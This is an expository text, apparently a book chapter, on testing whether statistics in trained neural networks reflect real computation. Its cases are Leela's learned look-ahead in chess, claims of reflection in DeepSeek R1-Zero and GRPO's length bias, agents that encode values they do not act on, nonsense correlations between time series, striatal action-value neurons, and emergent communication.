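Leela Chess Zero, the chess program whose preferences Sandmann and colleagues steered, normally uses search to choose its moves, as AlphaZero does. Its neural network also plays strongly without search, though it is given only the current position and runs once per move. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether the network represents its own later moves and uses them to choose the next one.

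The network is a 15-layer transformer. It keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, and its attention heads pass information between squares. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles that have a single winning move and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved but a smaller, weaker Leela network did not. In one of them, White puts a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its activity at h4 should affect how strongly it prefers the knight move.

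They tested this by activation patching, which means copying part of a network's activity from one input to another. They altered the position slightly, for instance by adding or removing a piece, in a way that changed Leela's top move but hardly affected the weaker network. Then they ran Leela on the original position, but replaced the activity for one square in one layer with the corresponding activity from the altered position. If the probability of the winning move fell, the original activity for that square had carried information the network needed. They measured the fall in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the winning move.

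In layer 10, replacing the activity at the square of the player's second move, such as h4, lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 13%. Apart from that square, the altered square and the square of the first move, the most important square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

Jenner and colleagues next found that one attention head in layer 12 often passes information from the square of the player's second move to the square of the first. Each head has 4,096 attention entries, one for every pair of squares. Setting only the entry for this pair to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 to zero together. The effect was smaller in most puzzles, so this cannot be the only route.

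The square h4 might be important in such positions whether or not the network looks ahead. Another experiment makes this less likely. Some heads connect squares that are a knight's move apart, and others do the same for bishops or rooks. Jenner and colleagues took the heads for the piece that would make the second move and blocked the information leaving that move's square. In 60% of puzzles, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. The network therefore depends on what that piece could do from its future square.

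Finally, they trained a probe to predict the player's second move from the network's activity. The probe predicted the move's destination with up to 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random connections. Together with the patching and blocked-head experiments, this is strong evidence that the network represents a later move and uses it.

The evidence that Leela looks ahead applies to the positions Jenner and colleagues selected. They left out every puzzle that a weaker network could solve and every puzzle that Leela failed. They also chose altered positions that had a large effect on Leela and a small effect on the weaker network, which favours parts of the network that do something sophisticated. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, in 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of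 the original set. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they did not test whether it compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025) extended their work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines, but that this varies greatly with the position.

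### Solutions that the network finds and loses

Jenner and colleagues could not study look-ahead in puzzles that Leela failed, because they could not assume that it represented the right moves there. By reading out a choice of move after every layer, Sandmann and colleagues found failed puzzles in which it did. For each readout, they switched off the contributions of all later layers and passed the result to the network's output stage. This also creates an unnatural state, but the resulting moves were sensible. In a tournament between the layers, the rating rose from 351 for the input alone to 2,268 for the full network.

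In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. Using the earlier study's filters, Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. They also required that, after the correct first move, the network gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50%. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network's final choice was a quiet move. In 97.0%, the network's value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose.

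Look-ahead might have failed in these positions, so they repeated all three kinds of test. The square of the player's second move again had an unusually large effect, though somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles. Removing the single attention entry again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. The probe found the second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

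Researchers can therefore show that a computation is present and affects the output, and still predict the wrong move. The tests all measure changes in the probability of the correct move, which can depend heavily on look-ahead even when the network gives another move a higher probability. In one forgotten puzzle, removing the attention entry cut the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, but the network would not have played that move in either case. Another example may be the checkmate that Lin and colleagues traced in a newer Leela network, which rated another check higher.

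It is less certain that look-ahead produced the correct move in the middle layers. Sandmann and colleagues examined forgotten puzzles in which patching had revealed look-ahead and the correct move still led in the second-to-last layer. Removing the attention entry made the correct move lose its lead in 29.9% of these puzzles. In the rest, information about the later move may have arrived by other routes, or simpler patterns may have been enough to favor the correct move.

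Late layers pushed the correct move aside as they increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. Sandmann and colleagues therefore weakened Leela's preference for reducing threats, using the same edit that had raised its score on ordinary puzzles. The edited network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, or about 6,200.

This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the loss, but the edit does more than restore lost solutions. Among 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the edited network solved 62.4% of the forgotten ones and 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. The latter had no solutions to restore, so a general shift towards bold moves must explain part of the gain. The edited network also failed 129 puzzles that it had solved before the edit, while solving 519 that it had previously failed.

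Sandmann and colleagues tested whether training had rewarded these safe moves by giving the forgotten puzzles to the search that the network learns to imitate. On average, the search devoted 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, so training on these positions would have pushed the network towards the solution. They think such positions were most likely absent from training, and that a preference that works well in ordinary games carried over to them. The final layer, where most of the forgetting occurs, improves play overall, raising the network's tournament rating from 1,670 to 2,268. With search, Leela recovers forgotten solutions if it has enough time, but it needs more search when it uses the final layer's move probabilities than when it uses the previous layer's.

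## Language models trained by reinforcement: do longer answers and words of self-correction show reflection?

To find signs of planning in Sokoban and chess, researchers had to search the networks' internal activity. A language model that solves maths problems writes out its working, which may include remarks such as "Wait, let me check that". This makes it easy to track, throughout training, how long the answers are and how many words suggest self-correction. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, note that people often take lengthening answers as a sign that a model has learned to reflect, which here means checking earlier steps and changing its approach after finding a mistake.

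### Reward for correct answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its network gives every possible next token a probability, and a program draws one at random according to those probabilities. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the question plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the set of probabilities. A base model has only learned to predict how text continues, and it learned this mostly from web pages and books.

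The Chinese company DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, explain that they skipped the usual stage of training on worked solutions because human solutions might limit what the model tries. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program rewarded an answer for a correct final result and for putting the working and the result between the right tags, regardless of what the working contained.

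The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares the answers to one question with each other:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more probable and those of answers with a negative advantage less probable.

### The curves of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME, an American maths contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew steadily longer. A longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), also tracks ten words that three experts associated with reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check". Their count rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

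In one answer, the model interrupted its algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the start of the problem. Guo and colleagues concluded from such passages and the curves that the model had developed reflective strategies by itself and that these substantially improved its performance.

DeepSeek's count of ten self-correction words is weak evidence of reflection. Longer answers contain more of nearly every word, and the list includes "but" and "however", which occur in any argument. On 500 maths questions, Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero's correct answers were 8.0 times as long as the base model's, and its wrong answers 7.9 times as long. If DeepSeek counted words per answer, a five- to sevenfold rise would mean that the ten words became no more common as a share of the text. The comparison is rough because the two measurements may come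 from different questions.

The spike in "wait" also came close to step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the limit on answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens and both length and accuracy jumped. Answers that the old limit would have cut off could now reach a result, which would raise accuracy, length and word counts together even if the model reasoned as before. But the new limit can't explain the occasional use of "wait" thousands of steps earlier.

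### Self-correction before reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning had created self-correction, the base model should lack it. Liu and colleagues therefore gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 maths questions. They searched its answers for words such as "recheck" and "reconsider", had another language model judge whether the answers contained self-reflection, and combined the two results. They left "wait" off their list because it caused too many false alarms. Even "check again" could mislead, because one answer used it for the routine step of trying the next number.

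The base model already produced a fair amount of self-correcting text. When answering a question about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." It probably learned this from its training text. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this text contained many examples of step-by-step reasoning, as well as web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero corrected itself more often than the base model, so reinforcement learning seems to have strengthened an existing tendency. This does not show whether self-correction improves the answers.

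The wording is even weaker evidence of reflection in DeepSeek's next model, R1. Annotators rewrote samples of R1-Zero's working in a conversational style, another model extended this to more examples, and DeepSeek trained R1 on the results. The company warns that R1's vivid reasoning style mainly reflects these choices. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that "wait" and "alternatively" often mark places where the model reconsiders earlier text. The words therefore help readers find such passages, but they don't show whether a passage affected the result.

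### A term that favours long wrong answers

Liu and colleagues also found a reason why answers might grow longer without getting better. For each question, GRPO as its inventors published it in 2024 maximises

(1/G) × sum over answers of [(1/|o|) × sum over tokens of (p_new / p_old) × A]

The formula leaves out a limit on how far each update can go. G is the number of answers, |o| is the length of an answer in tokens, and A is its advantage. The ratio p_new / p_old compares a token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the answer, and starts at 1. The factor 1/|o| spreads the advantage evenly over the answer, so each token gets a push proportional to A/|o|.

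Suppose the model writes four answers and two are correct. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantage is +1 for the correct answers and −1 for the wrong ones. The last column shows the push if the algorithm instead divides by the same constant, here 1,000, for every answer.

| Answer | Length in tokens | Push per token, divided by length | Push per token, divided by 1,000 |
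|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 100 | +0.01 | +0.001 |
| Correct, long | 1,000 | +0.001 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, short | 100 | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| Wrong, long | 1,000 | −0.001 | −0.001 |

If one wrong answer is ten times as long as another, an algorithm that divides by answer length discourages each token of the longer one only a tenth as strongly. Over many questions, dividing by length favours long answers among the wrong ones and short answers among the correct ones. The effect on average length depends on the share of answers that are wrong, and on hard questions most are.

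Two other papers describe the same bias. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a simpler training method that used both correct and wrong answers led to longer outputs than one that used only correct answers. According to *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025), GRPO tends to make answers shorter when it trains only on correct ones and longer when it trains only on wrong ones.

How much the term contributed to the growth in R1-Zero's answers is less certain. The objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* uses the probability of the whole answer and doesn't divide by length, although the company's code may have done so. R1-Zero's correct answers also grew as much as its wrong ones, even though the term favours short correct answers. A tendency to write long answers could have spread from wrong answers to correct ones, because the model can't predict at the start whether it will succeed.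 R1-Zero also solved harder questions than the base model, and these usually need longer answers.

### Training without the term

To test their explanation, Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on maths problems with GRPO and with a corrected version, Dr. GRPO. At first, answer length rose with reward under both algorithms. Later, when reward was improving more slowly, answers kept growing under GRPO, while their length stayed under control under Dr. GRPO. On five maths benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers than the one trained with GRPO, and its accuracy was similar. A Llama model with extra maths training showed the same contrast in length.

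This is good evidence that much of the later growth did nothing for accuracy. But Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always or nearly never gets right, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the length term. The early growth remained, so the bias can't be the only reason for longer answers, and some of that growth may have helped accuracy.

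Other researchers had reproduced the joint rise of length and accuracy with PPO, an algorithm whose published formula doesn't divide by length. But Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO programs they checked do divide by length, so these reproductions don't rule out the bias. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports that length and accuracy rose together in most of its models, but that unstable training sometimes lengthened answers by making a model repeat itself until it reached the length limit.

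### Answers that change course

If self-reflection helps, answers that contain it might be correct more often. Liu and colleagues took each question on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight attempts, collected 100 answers to it, and compared the accuracy of those with and without self-reflection. The answers with self-reflection were no more accurate on nearly half of the questions but were more accurate on the rest, so the result refutes only the claim that self-reflection always helps.

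d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, studied changes of course throughout training. They trained three fairly small models with GRPO and collected over a million answers from successive checkpoints. The tasks were maths problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars aside to free one from a crowded grid. After a filter for cue words, the language model GPT-4o judged whether an answer had dropped one approach for another. Only 6.31% of answers contained such a shift, and shifts did not become more frequent with training.

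For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2.57% of the answers with a shift were correct, compared with 16.44% of the others. Most of this gap comes from mixing the tasks:

| Task | Answers with a shift | Correct with a shift | Correct without a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswords | 1.22% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Maths | 2.65% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Rush Hour | 14.32% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

About 83% of the shifts occurred in Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved whether it changed course or not. In crosswords, answers with a shift were correct more often, but the difference was not statistically significant among answers to the same clue. In maths, answers with a shift were correct less often, but comparing answers to the same problem reduced the gap from 18.4 to 8.3 percentage points, which suggests that the model changed course more often on hard problems.

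The remaining 8.3 points could arise because models change course when an attempt is already likely to fail, so they don't show that shifts do harm. To test whether shifts themselves affect accuracy, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had the models answer each question a second time with an added cue: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy in maths rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. On the second attempt, 50,574 wrong answers became correct and 23,500 correct ones became wrong. In crosswords, accuracy rose by only 0.45 points, and in Rush Hour it stayed near zero.

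In the notation introduced for the T-shaped maze, P(correct | shift) was lower than average in maths, while the prompt to reconsider, which is closer to do(shift), raised accuracy. The comparison isn't exact because a spontaneous shift happens in the middle of an answer, while the prompt came with a second attempt. Part of the gain may also come from the second attempt itself or from the request to work step by step. A second attempt with a neutral sentence of the same length would help show how much the request to reconsider contributed.

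The models in this study are also a limited guide to R1-Zero. Qwen2.5-1.5B improved only from 31% to 35% in maths over 950 training steps. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro included DeepSeek-R1 for comparison, and it too did worse when it changed its approach. But R1 solved only about 53% of the problems in their tests, compared with 97.3% of the same set in DeepSeek's own evaluation, so their length limit or strict marking may have affected the result.

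### Teaching the behaviour before training

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, varied how much self-correcting text a model had seen before reinforcement learning. Their task was Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which are similar in size, started at similarly low levels. After the same training, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

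From the start, Qwen checked its results, set subgoals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama. It also backtracked more often, abandoning approaches that weren't working. Gandhi and colleagues briefly trained Llama on worked examples with these behaviours, then repeated the reinforcement learning. When the examples included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen or more. Examples with the same behaviours but wrong solutions worked equally well. Two control sets, one with empty working and one with placeholder tokens of matching length, left Llama at about 30 to 35%.

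The placeholder control shows that length alone was not enough. But the placeholders also removed the arithmetic and the trial combinations, so this comparison can't establish that backtracking in particular made the difference. In a second, fairer comparison, Gandhi and colleagues divided maths texts from the web into those with the four behaviours and those with little sign of them, and rewrote both sets in the same format. They then trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of one set or the other before reinforcement learning. Llama reached Qwen's level with the first set but improved little with the second. The two sets may also have differed in other ways, such as subject or difficulty.

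Together, the experiments are good evidence that such examples help a model learn from reward, at least in Countdown. They don't show that a particular check affects a particular answer. During reinforcement learning, the model that had seen all four behaviours came to check and backtrack more often, but to set subgoals and work backwards less often.

Late in training, Qwen's wording changed in the opposite direction. It stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another without comment until it found a solution. A count of checking words would have fallen, although the model was still searching and rejecting wrong combinations.

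*Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) comes closer to removing self-correction from a finished model. In it, Llama models learned to output a special token when they should return to an earlier step of a Countdown solution. They did considerably better than a baseline without this training, even with backtracking disabled during the test. Allowing one step back improved accuracy further. Part of the benefit therefore came from the training and part from the backtracking itself.

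Experimenters could test a model like R1-Zero directly by blocking "wait" and similar words while it writes and, as a control, blocking equally common neutral words. If accuracy dropped more when the self-correction words were blocked, that would show that those words matter. No difference would be harder to interpret, because the model might check its work in other words or, like Qwen, without saying so. To test the checking itself, experimenters could delete whole passages of rechecking and let the model continue from there.

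### Agents that act against values they encode

A model's internal activity can also contain useful information that its choices don't reflect. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examines this in three language models acting as agents (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B), which were given instructions but no further training. The agents often went back and forth between the same places, and Luo and colleagues asked whether they failed to evaluate their options or failed to act on the evaluation.

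In the first task, the agent crosses a 5-by-5 grid with hidden obstacles. It sees only the four neighbouring squares, but each prompt lists everything it has seen so far. Luo and colleagues defined the value of a move as minus the length of the shortest remaining path, treating unseen squares as free. They trained a linear probe to predict the values of the four moves from the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. The probe also ranked moves correctly where a known obstacle forced a detour, so it was not relying only on the straight-line distance to the goal.

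The second task, WebShop, is a simulated online shop where the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description. Nobody can calculate the exact value of clicking on a product, so Luo and colleagues let the model continue 40 times after each click and averaged the final rewards. Their probe compared the activity for two products and predicted which click had the higher average with about 80% accuracy.

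They then compared the agents' choices with the probes' predictions:

| Task | Model | Agent wrong, probe right | Agent right, probe wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 1.8% |
| Grid | GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 0.1% |
| Grid | Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 0.2% |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-7B | 43.9% | 8.3% |
| WebShop | GPT-OSS-20B | 39.8% | 12.7% |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-32B | 39.8% | 9.5% |

In the grid, when the agent chose a worse move, the information needed for a better one could almost always be decoded. For WebShop, Luo and colleagues kept only situations in which the model sometimes clicked on a different product when asked repeatedly. The model may have had no clear preference in those situations, so the WebShop figures probably overstate how often it acts against the decoded values in general.

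The probes learned from values that the researchers supplied, so they may combine pieces of information that the network never combines into a value. Luo and colleagues therefore tried to make the agent prefer the action that the probe ranked higher by editing the network's activity. Shifting the activity just enough to change the probe's output had little effect on the agent's preferences. Larger shifts in the same direction worked in some layers, but not consistently.

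A second kind of edit worked better. For the grid, Luo and colleagues took pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one square was free or blocked, and fitted

change in activity ≈ B × change in decoded values

where B is a table of weights. For WebShop, they fitted the same kind of rule to differences between products. To favour an action, they then added the change in activity that the rule associates with a higher value for it. In the later layers, this shifted the agents' preferences more reliably than the probe's direction did.

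With these edits, Qwen2.5-7B reached the goal on 30 of 100 test grids instead of 14. GPT-OSS-20B went from 58 to 64 and Qwen2.5-32B from 59 to 68, smaller gains that chance might explain. In WebShop, where the reward can range from 0 to 1, the average rose from 0.473 to 0.501 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.417 to 0.458 for GPT-OSS-20B and from 0.358 to 0.452 for Qwen2.5-32B.

The controls are stricter for the grid than for WebShop. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) told language models that an expert favoured a particular wrong answer, then edited the activity along a direction that encoded which answer the expert had named. The edit had a larger effect than one in a random direction, which seemed to show that the models used this information. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect. Luo and colleagues used a similar control for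 the grid: they scrambled the pairing of values and activity and fitted the rule again. For WebShop, they only rearranged the numbers in the finished edit, which is closer to choosing a random direction. In both tasks, the controls did not consistently reproduce the pattern.

Luo and colleagues conclude that the agents represent values but don't reliably use them. The weak effect of the probe's direction fits this, but the probe may instead have found a direction that merely correlates with the one the network uses, as the probe for the Sokoban agent's path apparently did. The more successful edit doesn't isolate value either, because blocking a square in the grid changes the network's information about that square as well as the values of the moves, and the agent may respond to the apparent obstacle. Luo and colleagues fitted their rule only to pairs in which the blocked square changed the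 length of a path. Pairs in which it changed no path length would be a useful control, because an edit derived from them should have little effect if the agent responds to value.

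## Why a statistic can rise with reward without being used, and which tests tell the difference

A statistic can rise with reward for at least five reasons that don't require the agent to use it. The cases above contain examples of each:

- Both curves may simply trend. In Pong, attention to the agent's own paddle rose at about the same time as the score. In Sokoban, the decoded plans became clearer as the agent gained more from extra thinking time.
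- The training data may contain a proxy. The coin in CoinRun always lay at the end of the level, and the opponent's paddle in Pong always followed the ball.
- Something inside the network may drive both the statistic and the performance. A chess network that begins to respond to free captures can look as if it has begun to value mobility.
- Base rates may produce the pattern. A database agent that builds no index for half of its queries will often end up relying on an existing index, even if it ignores which indexes exist.
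- The statistic may be a side effect of the training objective or the learning rule. Dividing by answer length weakens the penalty on long wrong answers, so a language model's answers can grow without getting better. Pricing agents that update only the price they just tried can keep prices high without punishing anyone.

Trends affect every statistic that researchers track through training, so they need the closest look.

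### Why trending curves correlate

Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, compared the share of marriages held in the Church of England with the death rate for each year from 1866 to 1911. Both fell, and their correlation was 0.95. With 46 independent pairs of unrelated numbers, the correlation typically differs from zero by about 0.147 (1/√46), so by the usual test the odds against a chance result are many millions to one. Yule thought the correlation was meaningless. The test assumes that each year's value is independent of the previous year's, but both series changed gradually.

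To explain the effect, Yule used two identical waves, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Their correlation over a full cycle is zero. But in a short window each wave is nearly a straight line, so their correlation is usually close to +1 or −1, and values near zero are the rarest. A training run is often like one of these short windows, because many of its curves mostly rise or mostly fall.

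The effect can also occur without a steady trend. A random walk is a running total of random steps, so it drifts without any direction. *Yule's "Nonsense Correlation" Solved!*, by Ernst, Shepp and Wyner, reports simulations of pairs of independent random walks with 10,000 steps each, in which the middle 95% of the correlations ranged from −0.83 to 0.83. The effect comes from adding up the steps, since the correlation between the steps themselves tends to zero as the series get longer.

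Longer series and other measures of correlation don't solve the problem. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, studied correlations that use only the order of the values. One of these, Spearman's, has a standard deviation that stays near 0.47 however long the two independent walks are. But with 2,000 points, the usual test counts any correlation above 0.044 as significant. This threshold shrinks as the series get longer, so the probability of a false alarm approaches 1. Shuffling one of the series to estimate what chance would produce also fails, because it destroys the gradual drift that causes the problem.

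For some series, there is a simple estimate of how many independent observations they are worth. Let a be the correlation between each value of one series and its next value, called the lag-one autocorrelation, and let b be the same for the other series. Then N observations count as about

effective sample size = N(1 − ab) / (1 + ab)

*Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* (Afyouni, Smith and Nichols, 2019) traces this formula to a 1935 paper by Bartlett. Suppose a researcher has 100 checkpoints, and both the statistic and the reward have a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.95. Then ab is 0.9025, and the effective sample size is 100 × 0.0975 / 1.9025, or about 5. To be significant at the 5% level, a correlation has to reach about 0.20 with 100 independent observations and about 0.88 with 5.

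Saving checkpoints twice as often doesn't help, because neighbouring checkpoints would be more alike. If the autocorrelation fades at a constant rate, a and b would rise to √0.95, or about 0.975, and the effective sample size for the 200 checkpoints would still be about 5. If either series had no autocorrelation, ab would be 0 and the effective sample size would equal the number of checkpoints.

The formula assumes that the two series are unrelated, that each fluctuates around a fixed level, and that the autocorrelation fades at a constant rate. A reward curve that climbs and then levels off violates the second assumption, so the result can serve as a warning but not as a reliable correction. *Asymptotics of Yule's nonsense correlation for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck paths* (2025) notes that nonsense correlations disappear in long series if the series are sufficiently stationary (roughly, their behaviour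 doesn't change over time) and have short enough memory.

Afyouni and colleagues correlated the activity of a region in one person's brain with that of 114 regions in another person's. The two recordings were unrelated, but 40 of the 114 correlations were significant by the usual test. With a more general correction for autocorrelation, 3 remained significant, fewer than the 6 or so expected by chance.

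A simple remedy is to correlate the changes between checkpoints instead of the levels. Suppose the reward at five checkpoints is 0, 4, 6, 9 and 10, and a statistic is 1.0, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.8. Their correlation is 0.96 because both rise. The changes are 4, 2, 3 and 1 for the reward and 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 for the statistic, and the correlation between these changes is exactly 0.

### Neurons that seemed to represent action values

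Neuroscientists have faced the same problem with learning animals. Many believe that neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, represent the values of possible actions, much like the Q-values of a Q-learning agent. To find such neurons, researchers record neural activity while an animal learns which of two actions brings more reward. They estimate the two action values from the animal's choices and rewards, then test whether each neuron's activity is related to them. They classify a neuron as an action-value neuron if its activity is significantly related to exactly one of the two values. Studies of this kind have reported that 12 to 40% of neurons in the striatum meet this criterion.

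Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, applied the method to neurons that could not have represented the values in question. They simulated an agent learning to choose between two actions and matched its action values with activity from elsewhere:

| Source of the activity | Classified as action-value neurons |
|---|---|
| Simulated neurons that do represent an action value | 42% |
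| Simulated random walks | 42% |
| Motor cortex of a monkey in an unrelated experiment | 36% |
| Auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats | 23% |
| Basal ganglia (which include the striatum) of rats in a different learning task | 43% |

Just under 10% should qualify by chance. The activity and the action values both change slowly, so they often drift together. Doubling the length of the simulated experiment did not reduce the errors.

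Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed two remedies for the drift. One is to compare each neuron's activity with action values from its own session and from other sessions. The neuron qualifies only if the relation to its own session is unusually strong. Under this test, random walks qualified only at chance level, while 29% of the simulated action-value neurons still qualified. In the recordings from rat basal ganglia, this time compared with the rats' own action values, the share of neurons that qualified fell from 32% to 3.6%.

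The other remedy is to change the experiment so that four situations, marked by colours and with different reward probabilities, appear in random order. After learning, researchers relate neural activity to the reward probabilities. Because these probabilities now have no autocorrelation, a slow drift in activity cannot keep matching them. In simulations, this test identified 59% of action-value neurons and mistook 8.5% of random walks for action-value neurons.

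A second problem would remain even without drift, because an agent can learn by directly adjusting how often it chooses each action, without computing action values. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated such an agent, with neurons that followed its probability of choosing one action. Of these neurons, 38% qualified as action-value neurons. The probability of choosing an action is related to both estimated action values, but in noisy data often only one relation is significant. They suggest testing each neuron against both the sum and the difference of the reward probabilities. An action-value neuron should be related to both, but a neuron that follows the choice probability should be related only to the difference. In simulations, 32% of action-value neurons and 5% of the others passed both tests.

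The original claim may still be right. Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, reanalysed their own recordings with several stricter tests. Even when they compared sessions, more neurons than expected by chance represented action values in several brain areas, including parts of the striatum. They warn that comparing sessions can be too strict, because the better side switched at every block in all their sessions and action values from different sessions were therefore correlated. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* later reported that stimulating dopamine neurons in mice was enough to create action-value signals in some striatal neurons.

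Researchers could apply the session comparison to agents by correlating a statistic from one training run with the reward curves of other runs. If these correlations are just as high, the correlation within the run is no evidence of a specific link. But reward curves from different runs tend to have similar shapes, so the comparison could also hide a real link, as Shin and colleagues warn.

### Messages that the listener ignores

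*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) shows how a common cause inside a network can create a misleading statistic. The researchers trained pairs of agents on one-round games. Both agents see the payoffs for every combination of actions, which change at random from round to round. The agents take turns sending a message, then act at the same time. Sending a message carries no penalty, and messages have no fixed meaning, so the agents would have to develop a code to communicate.

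One way to look for a code is to measure whether an agent's messages match its own later actions. Lowe and colleagues call this positive signaling and measure it by speaker consistency:

speaker consistency = sum over actions a and messages m of p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))]

Here p(a, m) is the share of rounds in which the agent sends message m and then takes action a. If an agent has two actions, takes each half the time, and always sends one message before the first action and a different one before the second, its speaker consistency is log 2, or about 0.69. If its messages are unrelated to its actions, its speaker consistency is 0.

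In games with two actions, the agents' speaker consistency reached 0.202, far higher than for agents with random messages, and one agent clearly signalled its next action. Lowe and colleagues then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random one before it arrived, so the messages could no longer influence anyone. Speaker consistency was still 0.198.

This happens because the action and the message come from two output layers that read the same internal activity. Training makes this activity differ between situations that call for different actions, so the message layer tends to produce different messages for them too. Even when Lowe and colleagues left the message layer untrained, speaker consistency was 0.171. With separate networks for actions and messages, it fell to 0.028. In games with four actions, it fell from 0.510 to 0.124, so separating the networks did not completely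 remove the consistency.

Like the untrained message layer, a probe reads activity that training has already arranged by action, so it may be able to predict many quantities that correlate with the action, including ones the network never uses.

The second measure, the causal influence of communication, tests for positive listening, which means that a message changes what the listener does. It uses the same formula, but a is now the listener's action. The experimenters hold the payoffs fixed, insert each possible message in turn, and record the listener's action probabilities. The result was within 2% of the value for a message with no effect in 89.3% of games with two actions and 99.9% of games with eight. In the published figures, that value is the logarithm of the number of messages, not 0. The listeners had little to gain from the messages, because the payoffs alone predicted the other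 agent's action almost as well.

### Tests, from weakest to strongest

Speaker consistency could be calculated from a record of play alone, but measuring causal influence required an intervention. The tests below go roughly from weakest to strongest.

1. Compare the agent with a baseline. Researchers can compute the same statistic for an agent that acts at random or for an untrained network, which costs very little. This tests whether base rates or the network's design are enough to explain the statistic. The baseline has to match the suspected explanation, so an indexing agent that skips half its queries needs a comparison with one that skips half at random. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in the brain of a dead fish. The paper gives a similar example from AI, in which a probe predicted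 whether film reviews were positive better than chance from the activity of a language model with random connections.

2. Train several agents that differ only in their random starting points. This shows whether a pattern was an accident of one run. It also provides independent observations, so 20 runs count as 20, while 100 checkpoints from one run may count as 5. The cost is 20 times as much training. A proxy in the training data will be present in every run, however.

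3. Remove the trend by correlating changes instead of levels. This costs nothing and guards against curves that merely climb together. But changes are noisier than levels, and the test can miss effects that are slow or delayed. It also fails when one event moves both curves. When DeepSeek raised its limit on answer length, for example, length and accuracy jumped together.

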